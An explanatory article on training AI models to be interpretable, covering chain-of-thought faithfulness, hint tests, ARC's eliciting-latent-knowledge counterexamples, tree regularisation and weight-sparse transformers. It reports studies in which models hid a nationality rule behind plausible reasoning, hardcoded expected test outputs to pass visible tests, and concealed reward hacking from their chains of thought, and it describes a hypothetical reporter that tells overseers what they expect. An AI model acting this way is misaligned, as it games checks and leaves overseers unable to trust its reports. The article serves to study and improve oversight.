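# Training AI models to be easier to interpret

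## What it means to train a model to be interpretable

Training a model to be interpretable means changing how a neural network is trained so that people can understand it more easily. It is part of interpretability, the study of how AI systems arrive at their outputs. Most interpretability researchers try to work out what an already trained model does. A smaller group changes what training rewards or penalises, hoping that the resulting model will either write down its reasoning accurately or compute in a way that a person can trace.

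### Networks, losses and rewards

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. A neuron is a single position in a layer and holds one activation at a time. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with the input. A language model is a network whose last layer gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text, and running again.

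Training sets a model's weights by reducing the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the output was. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss on that word is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the model gave it a probability of 0.1, the loss would be about 2.3. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. It shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a vast amount of text.

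In post-training, the next stage, developers often use a reward instead. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response, a rule or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the simplest form, in which every token gets a reward of zero except the last, which gets the score for the whole response. Models trained this way usually write a chain of thought, which is the reasoning that comes before the answer. Because the model computes each new token from all the text before it, it can use intermediate results from the chain of thought to reach the answer. But it can also compute the answer directly from the question, through activations that are never written out as words.

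Researchers often study those activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from them. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell whether a hint planted in a question was swaying the model, using the activations at the end of the hint. Across their three tasks, the probes were right on 83 to 91 per cent of examples outside their training data. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. A stronger kind of finding is a circuit, the subset of a network's parts and connections that suffices for one behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off everything else and checking that the model still shows the behaviour.

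### Why ordinary training leaves the inside unreadable

The ordinary training loss depends only on the model's outputs. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one computes them in ten clean steps and the other spreads the computation over a million weights. Developers often add a mild penalty on large weights, but small weights aren't necessarily easier to interpret.

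Ordinary training can even make a network harder to interpret. A network with more concepts to represent than neurons can lower its loss by letting concepts share neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, a network with two neurons could represent concept A by the pair of activations (1, 0), B by (−0.5, 0.87) and C by (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn on paper, these are three arrows from one centre, 120 degrees apart. To check for A, a later layer multiplies each current activation by the corresponding number in A's pair and adds the results. This gives 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or C is. If the network discards negative values, as many networks do, only the signal for A remains. Three concepts can therefore fit into two neurons, provided they seldom occur together (when A and B coincide, both signals fall to a half). A layer with thousands of neurons has room for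 far more of these nearly separate directions.

Sharing neurons in this way makes the network harder to interpret. In the example, the first neuron is −0.5 for both B and C, and the second is 0 both when A is present and when nothing is, so inspecting one neuron at a time reveals very little about what the network is representing. Much interpretability work after training consists of separating such mixtures. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks built for this purpose, to find directions in the activations that correspond to particular reasoning behaviours.

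A chain of thought avoids superposition because it is written in ordinary words, but rewarding right answers still gives a model no incentive to explain them. *Do models say what they learn?*, an unreviewed write-up of preliminary experiments, gives an example. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter chat model judge loan applications and rewarded it for the "correct" decision, which they had defined as approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model could earn up to 2 points for the decision and up to 1 for format and validity, but none for its explanation. After training, its decisions followed the nationality rule about 99.5 per cent of the time on 2,000 new applications, but its reasoning never gave nationality as a factor. When an applicant's expenses exceeded income by $1,090, the model's reasoning described the gap as minor for a Canadian but as a high risk for an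 otherwise identical American.

The researchers then tried a causal intervention, which means changing an internal state or a piece of text to see whether the answer changes. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old reasoning and let the model decide again. Roughly 85 per cent of the decisions stayed the same. The written reasoning therefore mostly determined the decision, but it left out the fact that had shaped the reasoning. An answer can depend on a chain of thought that does not explain it well. However, this was a chat model, and its earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality.

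### Two aims and their formulas

Researchers who train models to be interpretable have one of two aims. Some want the model's written reasoning to match the computation that produced the answer. Others want the computation itself to be simple enough to follow, whether or not the model writes anything. Achieving one aim does not guarantee the other. A model's written reasoning could be accurate while its activations stay in superposition, and a model with small, clean circuits could still write misleading explanations.

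For simpler computation, the general form is

loss = task loss + λ × complexity

The added quantity is a penalty term. "Complexity" is whatever measure the researchers choose, such as the number of connections in use or the total size of the activations, and λ (lambda) is a number that sets how much performance they will give up for simplicity. Suppose one network has a task loss of 2.00 and a complexity of 50, and another has a task loss of 2.05 and a complexity of 10. With λ at 0.001, the first network scores better because its total is lower, at 2.05 compared with 2.06. Raising λ to 0.01 changes the totals to 2.50 and 2.15, so the second network scores better.

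For matching reasoning, the form is

reward = task reward + λ × agreement

Here "agreement" measures how well the chain of thought fits what researchers can establish about the model's computation by probing it or by altering the text of the chain of thought. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards agreement in a slightly broader sense, scoring how much the answer depends on the chain of thought. A correct answer earns 1 point and the right format earns 0.2. Each correct response then receives a bonus between −λ and +λ, based on how it ranks on dependence among the correct responses to the same question. Wrong answers get no bonus, so a model cannot earn the bonus without answering correctly.

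Neither formula contains a term for good behaviour. In a code-repair experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models learned to pass the visible tests by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the bug. Three changes to training made the models state this trick in their chain of thought much more often, but they kept using it. Their pass rate approached 1 on the visible tests and stalled at about 0.32 on hidden ones. The changes still help with monitoring, because an overseer can catch a shortcut that the model states in its chain of thought.

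### Four routes into training

The most direct way to train a model to be interpretable is to add a penalty to the loss that measures how hard the model is to interpret. The gradient of this measure gives a separate correction for each weight, but only works if the measure changes smoothly. A count of non-zero weights changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient, so researchers often use the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. Correcting each weight so precisely is also risky, because training will lower the penalty in any way it can, including ways that leave the computation as hard to understand as before.

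A reward provides much less information for training, only one score per response, but almost any measure can be used because no gradient has to pass through it. The score can come from a text match, a probe's output or another model's judgment. A common method samples several responses to the same question, compares their scores and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Researchers can also use the measure to filter training examples. The model writes many responses, and the researchers train only on those that pass, using the ordinary loss. Hong and colleagues tried this method, known as rejection sampling, alongside reinforcement learning.

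With a hard constraint, the developer builds the network so that the unwanted complexity cannot arise. In weight-sparse models, for example, nearly all weights are exactly zero. Training then optimizes performance within that limit and has nothing to trade it off against. The other three routes make the measuring tool part of training, and researchers disagree about how far it can still serve as a check afterwards.

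### Faithfulness and the hint test

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines it similarly and adds that researchers usually have to infer unfaithfulness from inconsistent behaviour because the internal mechanisms are hard to read. Monitorability, a related property, is how well an observer can tell from the chain of thought what drove the model's behaviour. A chain of thought may be accurate at every step and still omit the one factor the observer needed.

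The standard way to catch such an omission is the hint test, and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, lays out a full version. Take a chemistry question with four options. The model first sees it plain and answers B. It then sees the same question with an added line in which a Stanford professor favours C, which is wrong. If the model stays with B or moves to D, the case drops out, because the hint did not demonstrably sway it. If the model moves to C, a judge (usually another language model) reads the chain of thought. Reasoning that cites the professor's view as a ground for the answer counts as faithful. Reasoning that builds a chemical argument for C and leaves the professor out counts as unfaithful. The result is a fraction:

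faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers

Young used six kinds of hint, including a claim that the model had picked the option before, an answer key left in the question's metadata, and a statement that the answer came from unauthorised access to a database. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs that included one, and the fraction is calculated only from those 10,276 runs.

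The six kinds come from Chen and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* made the test a reference point. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both are reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Their unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long explanation is no sign of a complete one. Chen and colleagues also found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, made chains of thought modestly more faithful, but the improvement then levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, a form of reward hacking (scoring well through a flaw in the reward), the model disclosed this in its chain of thought less than 2 per cent of the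 time. This is the most serious failure of disclosure, because reward hacking is what a monitor is meant to catch.

These percentages are hard to compare across studies. Young measured 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across his 12 open-weight models. It also depends on the grading method. On identical transcripts from Qwen3.5-27B, the rate was 68.3 per cent under one method and 98.9 per cent under another. The test can support a comparison before and after a change in training, provided the hints and grading method stay the same.

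The newest such comparison, by Yu and colleagues in October 2026, used four kinds of hint and Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Before training, the model acknowledged 20.2 per cent of the hints that swayed it. After ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers, the rate was 18.8 per cent, so the model did not show even the modest early gain that Chen and colleagues saw. With an added reward for dependence on the chain of thought, the rate reached 34.0 per cent. Hong and colleagues, who used a probe to determine whether a hint had influenced the answer, found similarly low rates in two models of about 8 to 9 billion parameters that had not been trained for faithfulness, with 28.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 23.1 per cent for Gemma 2.

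The rise in disclosure from 20 to 34 per cent is an incomplete measure of transparency because it leaves out how often the model follows hints. In the same experiment, the sycophancy score, averaged over the four hint types, doubled from 0.106 to 0.218. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both by measuring the share of all prompts with a cue on which the answer follows the cue and the reasoning does not disclose this. That share equals the rate of following times one minus the rate of disclosure. If Yu's sycophancy score is a rate of following hints, as the averaging suggests, the share rose from about 8 per cent before training to about 14 per cent after. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages, but it suggests that the trained model discloses a larger share of its hint-following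 and also follows more hints without disclosing them.

Gema and colleagues found the usual test too lenient in another way. A chain of thought can mention a cue in passing without recording the decision to act on it, so they counted a cue as disclosed only if the reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer. The usual test also puts the cue in the user's message, but a model that uses tools may find it in a retrieved email or a browsing history, so they tested cues that arrived through tools as well. On all 15 open-weight models they tested, disclosure was lower when the cue arrived through a tool, and lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. Training that improves results on the usual hint test may therefore not improve disclosure in these cases.

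### What to ask of each experiment

Evaluating an attempt to train a model to be interpretable requires checking whether the measure used in training improved, whether an independent measure also improved, whether a causal intervention confirmed the change, and what tradeoffs the training involved.

Training a model to improve a measure of interpretability may not improve even that measure. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports training a model with a reward for reasoning that influences its decisions, but neither the rewarded quantity nor the results of any separate audit improved. This is probably because the reward depended mostly on whether a span of reasoning was present, and hardly on its content. Results also varied more between repeated runs of the same training than between the two rewards, so a better score from a single run would have been weak evidence of improvement.

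If the measure improves, the next thing to look for is a held-out check, using an interpretability tool that wasn't used in training. Yu and colleagues used the hint test this way, and it separated rewards that sound almost alike. One alternative they tried rewarded a model when cutting its reasoning short changed the answer. This also measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning, but hint acknowledgment fell to 4.8 per cent.

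Training can raise the agreement score by changing either what a model reports or how it computes its answer, and it takes a causal intervention to tell which changed. Hong and colleagues found both effects. Training on factual questions and on hints changed the model's reports but left its computation mostly unchanged, while training on two-digit multiplication changed the computation so that it followed the written steps.

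Training a model to be interpretable can worsen its behaviour outside the training task. Yu's model became more accurate on unseen puzzles, at 46.8 per cent against 41.8 for ordinary reinforcement learning, but less willing to decline questions that have no answer. On one set of impossible questions, its refusal rate fell from 11.3 per cent to 4.0, compared with a fall to 7.6 under ordinary reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues suspect that this loss is inherent in the method, because a model that relies more on its own reasoning may reach an answer in that reasoning when it should refuse, and then give that answer.

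## Early proposals to penalise complexity, and their counterexamples

Before anyone rewarded language models for faithful reasoning, researchers had asked whether penalising complexity could make a model reveal what it had computed. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed a series of such penalties and looked for a counterexample to each. ARC works on the theory of AI alignment, and the report contains no experiments. It is useful because it shows, step by step, how a model could get a perfect score in training and still hide what matters.

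### The guarded diamond

The report's example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the equipment, which is too complicated for the vault's owner to operate. The system's main part, the predictor, takes the video so far from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

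Some sequences end badly but produce a video that looks fine. If a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, the owner still sees a diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must compute that the screen will be there, so its prediction depends on a fact that the video doesn't show. In this limited sense, it "knows" about the theft. Christiano and colleagues would add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

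People can supply reliable training answers only for cases they understand, so the obvious plan is to train the reporter on easy cases, including tampering that anyone would notice. This doesn't guarantee honest answers on hard cases, because two very different reporters would get every easy case right.

To describe the direct translator and the human simulator, the report supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond in the predictor's variables and reports which of the human's values matches its location. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted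 video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When a robber leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the training answers give the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces them and the direct translator doesn't.

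Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a remedy as a game. A "builder" proposes a way of training, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which it produces a dishonest reporter. They reject a proposal if the breaker finds one coherent case, however unlikely, because they want a method that still works on systems far more capable than people. A counterexample therefore shows that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

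The builder first tries better data. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and someone plans a break-in around flaw 9 and labels the result. An observer who thought only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 would miss the break-in, so a reporter that imitated the observer would get the label wrong. A reporter that imitated someone checking all hundred flaws would get it right, but would still miss an attack that relied on physics unknown to people. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but perhaps not everything the predictor has learned, at least not at a reasonable cost. The report therefore turns to penalties on how the reporter computes its answers.

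### Penalties on the reporter

Training would add each penalty, weighted by λ as before, to the reporter's error on the questions. If the training answers contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have equal error, so training favours whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always smaller for the direct translator.

One proposal is to penalise the complexity of the reporter, which is roughly the amount of information needed to specify it. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, while the direct translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. A reporter that answers a single kind of question needs very few of these rules.

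But the size of the human simulator depends only on the human's model, while the direct translator's rules may get longer as the predictor grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 1,000 units to specify. If the predictor represents solid objects, a rule for counting the people in a room might take 50 units. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the rule needs more steps to get from those to people, and once it passes 1,000 units the penalty favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physics example is unrealistic and has an upper limit, but they expect other mismatches between human and machine concepts to have the same effect. The argument succeeds as a worst-case argument, and it applies equally to weight decay, the common penalty on large weights.

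A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat, because the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed, while the human simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion. But these lookups become slow if the predictor has 10 trillion variables and each answer depends on many of them. The human simulator may also become slower, since it has to do its best at a difficult inference problem.

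The breaker therefore has to assume that a simulation can answer the training questions with little computation. Some inference problems are certainly too hard, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. But the direct translator would probably also fail on a question that depended on the message, so such a question wouldn't help to separate the two. The counterexample defeats the simple version of the penalty but not every version, because Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly built set of questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage in speed. They left this as a problem for further research.

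Another proposal is to penalise the reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late, or "downstream". The predictor computes the final video last, and an honest reporter shouldn't need it. The penalty could count all the computation behind the activations the reporter reads. It would also have to count the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read the raw inputs and redo the prediction itself. Suppose the robber's fake screen rips long after the theft. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed the rip, because the rip affects what people will believe.

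A more careful robber defeats this penalty. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once he has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet computed whether he will take it. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Here it stops after establishing that people will think so, and wrongly answers that the diamond is safe. The counterexample works as long as this shortcut saves computation somewhere in the training data, and the report gives no way to prevent that.

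The report also considers penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator relies on details of one predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal, and produces gibberish when attached to another. A human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with almost any predictor. But a human simulator could store a description of the intended predictor and produce gibberish when attached to any other. This takes little storage if the predictor can be described briefly, as a simulation of countless atoms under a few physical laws can. The reporter would then get the best possible score on the penalty while giving the same dishonest answers about the actual vault.

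Finally, training could penalise inconsistency between answers. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but only one leaves a visible trace. A reporter that mentions tampering only where the trace is visible is probably simulating a person. If the comparisons are chosen at random, a dishonest reporter would have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of situations, and honesty might become the easiest way to pass.

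The breaker responds with a reporter whose answers pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect such a reporter always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to establish the truth. They also suspect consistent false answers can take little computation to find, because the checks depend mostly on the human's model and not on the size of the predictor. But they call this argument "very far from watertight", and they think consistency checks make a penalty on computation time more promising. Christiano put the chance that the whole problem has a worst-case solution at about 50 per cent.

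ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* then offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training method that could handle all the known counterexamples. A proposal could win without solving the problem if refuting it required a new counterexample. ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and gave out $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. ARC told entrants that it suspected better data would not be enough, and that the loss would probably need a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

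### Penalties on the main model

The penalties in ARC's report apply to the reporter, not the predictor. Researchers could instead simplify the main model, so that there is less to translate. Wu, Hughes and colleagues had already tried this in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) with tree regularisation, which penalises a network if a small decision tree cannot imitate it. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is below some level, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision.

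The method fits a decision tree to the network's predictions, then calculates the average number of questions needed to reach a decision, called the average path length. If half the patients need one question, a quarter need two and a quarter need three, the average path length is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3, or 1.75. This average is the complexity term in the loss.

A decision tree changes in discrete steps, so its average path length has no useful gradient. The blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* explains that Wu and colleagues instead trained a second network to estimate the path length from the main network's weights, and used the gradient of that estimate. They restarted the second network's training whenever the main network had drifted too far from the second network's training examples.

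Wu and colleagues tested the method on medical data about sepsis and HIV. The networks stayed accurate, and people could step through their predictions more easily than those of networks trained with ordinary penalties on weights. According to the blog post, the networks also did much better than decision trees trained directly on the same task, but training took nearly twice as long. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) later addressed cases where one tree fits the whole network badly. They divided the inputs in advance into regions that made sense to people, and encouraged the network to resemble a small tree within each.

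The tree still only approximates the network. A commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* put their agreement at 85 to 90 per cent and asked what an overseer should do if something goes wrong in the remaining cases, but nobody had a good answer. Another doubted that the method would work for complex tasks such as image classification, where an accurate tree would be too large to read. A third asked why anyone would keep the network if the tree were accurate enough to replace it.

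Tree regularisation is also limited because its tree, like the ordinary training loss, depends only on the network's outputs. The penalty can therefore make a model's behaviour easier to summarise while its internal computation stays as hard to understand as before. Inspecting the tree wouldn't reveal this, so researchers would need a held-out check of the activations.

A comment on ARC's prize post, probably by Holden Karnofsky, proposed scoring a model directly on its internal concepts. The model would score higher if researchers studying its activations had an easier time and found more of interest. For example, a network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons match nothing familiar. Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, submitted proposals but was not eligible for a prize, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

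Cotra and Xu objected that human concepts may not be the most efficient ones for prediction, so a developer who imposed them could get a weaker predictor than a competitor who did not. ARC preferred to work on the reporter for the same reason. If training the reporter costs a tenth as much as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's cost adds only another tenth of the predictor's cost, while restricting the predictor might cost far more. They acknowledged that the proposal could work in practice if the performance loss were small and developers agreed to accept it.

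Christiano objected to the score itself. Training that rewards a model for having interesting neurons will produce neurons that look interesting, but they may play no part in the computation, and he knew of no definition that would guarantee that they did. Even a developer willing to accept a weaker model could therefore end up with one that only looked interpretable.

Tao Lin suggested measuring complexity by the length of the shortest explanation of a model's behaviour. This differs from program length. A few lines of code can compute the SHA-512 hash of the first 2,000 primes (a hash is a fixed-length string computed from some data), but explaining why the result is that string probably requires writing out the whole calculation. It also differs from computation time, since a short argument can explain a loop that runs a million times.

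In the diamond example, the hope is that a dishonest reporter uses the predictor's own information about the diamond and then does further computation. Explaining the dishonest reporter would then take everything needed to explain the direct translator, plus the extra computation. But a human simulator may never use that information. It can predict what a person would believe directly from the video, and if the human's model is simple enough, the simulator could have a shorter explanation than the direct translator. A defender of the idea also admitted that "explanation" was an intuitive and underspecified notion here, and a training program can't minimise a quantity that hasn't been defined.

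### Whether researchers can choose the concepts in advance

In *Why Not Just Train for Interpretability?*, John Wentworth objects to any method in which researchers decide beforehand what an interpretable network should look like. He argues that the world divides naturally into certain concepts, its preferred ontology, and that a network trained on the world divides in much the same way. A structure that looks simple to people may not match these divisions. Researchers who impose one are like someone who draws a map of New York City without looking at the city, finds that the map is wrong, and changes it, still without looking.

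Decision trees are his first example. Random forests, which combine many trees, were popular in the 2000s. They performed poorly by today's standards, and although people could often find readable parts, working out what the parts represented was about as hard as it is for neural networks now. He is almost as doubtful about sparsity. He agrees that the world is sparse in some sense, but a penalty on the sum of absolute activations is only a convenient way to get sparsity, and researchers have little evidence that these activations are the right thing to make sparse. If they guess wrong, the result is a mess, and they can tell that the guess failed but not which of its many details to change.

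A co-author of a paper on circuit sparsity replied that existing evidence rules out the strongest version of this argument. Sparse autoencoders rely on one crude assumption, that only a few concepts are active at a time. If researchers had to get most of the ontology right before making any progress, these tools should have found sparse but meaningless directions. Instead, the directions seem closer to real concepts than single neurons do. Making the connections sparse as well, as in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, simplified circuits that had previously taken a large, tangled set of autoencoder directions to describe. The co-author proposed adding constraints one at a time and checking whether each makes the model easier to understand.

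This is a good answer to Wentworth's claim that guessing gives no useful feedback. It is weaker evidence that the process will arrive at the right concepts, since the process could improve at each step and still stop well before reaching them.

Another commenter's experience further supports Wentworth. They had spent several months making a DNA language model easier to interpret, using an activation function designed for the purpose, and many neurons did match recognisable concepts. But they had hoped for one neuron for each of two known DNA patterns, CRP and FNR, both 22 base pairs long. Instead, the model had groups of neurons that each responded to a single position in these patterns. The most helpful tool was a grid showing how similar the activations were to one another, which requires no guess about what the concepts are.

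Commenters also disagreed about how much extra computation sparsity requires. One argued that a light penalty leaves a network about as messy as before, while a heavy one severely impairs it, and estimated that useful sparsity takes 100 to 1,000 times more computation in training. The same commenter noted that this extra computation could become unnecessary if researchers found the right structure, because the constraint would then help training. The circuit-sparsity co-author thought the estimate too pessimistic, since the team had made little effort to run its method efficiently, and argued that even a model 100 times behind the frontier would be very valuable if people could understand how it worked.

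## Transformers trained with nearly all weights set to zero

OpenAI's work on sparse circuits simplifies a language model by removing almost all its connections. Two earlier projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to simplify much smaller networks, one by penalising long connections and the other by changing how a network turns its last activations into probabilities.

### Two precursors in small networks

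In a brain, long connections between neurons take up space and energy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, copied this cost in a method they called brain-inspired modular training. They gave every artificial neuron a position in space and trained the network with

loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ (length × |weight|)

where the sum runs over all connections. (A similar term covers the constant that each neuron adds to its sum.) If every length were 1, the sum would be the L1 norm of the weights, which is the total of their absolute values. The weights 3, 0, −0.5 and 0 have an L1 norm of 3.5. Their L0 norm, which counts the weights that are not zero, is 2.

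Small corrections to the weights can leave a useful long connection in place, because moving it would require rebuilding it elsewhere. The training program therefore also swaps the positions of two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, whenever this lowers the penalty. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

The resulting networks were simple enough to draw. When Liu and colleagues trained one on two formulas that shared no variables, it split into two parts, one per formula. Another network, which learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, formed three modules. Removing any one of them cut its accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters, but a majority vote would survive the loss of one voter, so each module probably supplies part of the answer. The parts of a network can still be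 misunderstood even when the network is easy to draw.

The penalty worsened performance slightly on easy tasks and more on others. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, while the error on one formula rose about tenfold, from a very low level. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop processor within two hours. Liu and colleagues left open whether the method would work on language models.

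Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, changed the output instead. A language model stores a list of numbers w for each possible token and compares it with x, the activations of its last layer. Ordinarily it multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products to get a score, and converts the scores to probabilities. With harmonic loss, it measures the distance between the lists:

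dᵢ = ‖wᵢ − x‖

pᵢ = (1/dᵢⁿ) ÷ Σⱼ (1/dⱼⁿ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and n is a number that the researchers choose. For example, if n is 2 and there are only two tokens, at distances 1 and 2, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Training then computes the loss from these probabilities as usual.

An ordinary score has to grow without limit for a probability to approach 1, whereas a distance only has to fall to zero. Training therefore pulls each stored list towards a typical x for its token. In a one-layer network for handwritten digits, the weights looked like pictures of the digits, and accuracy was 92.49 per cent, compared with 92.50 per cent with the ordinary loss. Baek and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 128 million parameters. Its loss on new text was 3.146, compared with 3.159 for the standard version. Word pairs such as "jump, jumped" and "win,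 won" also formed more regular parallelograms when plotted.

So harmonic loss has almost no downside at this size. But the evidence from GPT-2 is about how the model represents words, and doesn't show that the computation in its intermediate layers is easier to follow. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026), which tries other measures of distance, describes research on the method so far as limited in scope.

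### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most current language models, with nearly all connection weights set to zero. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, called the residual stream, and each position in the list is a channel. Each layer in turn reads from channels and adds its results back. MLP layers consist of neurons that process each token separately. Attention layers consist of heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

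In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron reads from every channel. Most of the models in the OpenAI experiments had 2,048 channels, so explaining one dense neuron would mean explaining 2,048 incoming connections. Gao and colleagues wanted each neuron to have only a few. That should also make the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels, since every extra channel takes up a connection.

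Their training starts with a dense model and an ordinary optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights. After each adjustment, the program keeps a quota of weights in every matrix, those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. With a quota of two, a matrix containing the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would keep only 0.9 and −0.7. The optimiser still computes a gradient for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if its next adjustment makes it larger in absolute value than a surviving weight. The quota shrinks steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

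This is a hard constraint on the L0 norm, not a penalty. It fixes the exact number of remaining weights in advance, so a new connection has to displace an old one, however useful both are. Gao and colleagues also tried a penalty, based on a smooth approximation to the L0 norm, on a toy language task. It gave a slightly higher loss than the hard constraint at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often switched off all the weights, and the model stopped learning.

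Gao and colleagues made activations only mildly sparse, with about 1 in 4 nonzero at each point. They also kept one dense table in the model, showing how often each token follows each other token. People can read this table easily, and without it the sparse weights would have had to memorise the same frequencies.

### Circuit size as a measure

Gao and colleagues tested whether sparsity made the models easier to understand by measuring the size of the circuits behind 20 simple tasks. They had trained the models on Python code, and in each task the model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to choose the right command for adding to a variable, which depends on whether the program earlier defined the variable as a set or a string.

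A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

The researchers find each circuit by pruning. They attach an on-off switch to every node and leave the model's weights alone. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text. A second round of training then sets the switches to minimise

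task loss + k × number of nodes left on

where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. (A switch has no useful gradient, so the program borrows one from a smooth curve.) The search looks for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right continuation. The final score is the geometric mean of the number of edges over the 20 tasks, a kind of average that a single huge circuit can't dominate. Although this search uses a complexity penalty, the model's weights are already fixed, so the model cannot adapt to it.

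Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. The difference held across a range of target losses. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit from the sparse model, the model performed far worse on the task.

Sparsity itself explains some of this difference. If 50 nodes feed into another 50, a dense model has 2,500 edges between them. A model in which each node takes input from four others has 200, whether or not people can interpret the nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a small circuit is only a proxy for one that people can understand. They therefore picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each.

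### Closing a quotation

The quotation circuit depends on one attention head. The head computes a number called a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. (Most heads use several numbers for each of these, but this circuit needs only one.) The head then multiplies the query by each key. The larger the product, the more of that token's value the head copies to the current position.

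Suppose a program opens a string with a single quotation mark. The first MLP layer computes two numbers at that token. The first detects quotation marks and is positive for any opening mark. The second records the type and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, the attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore copies mainly the negative value from the opening mark, which raises the probability of a single closing mark.
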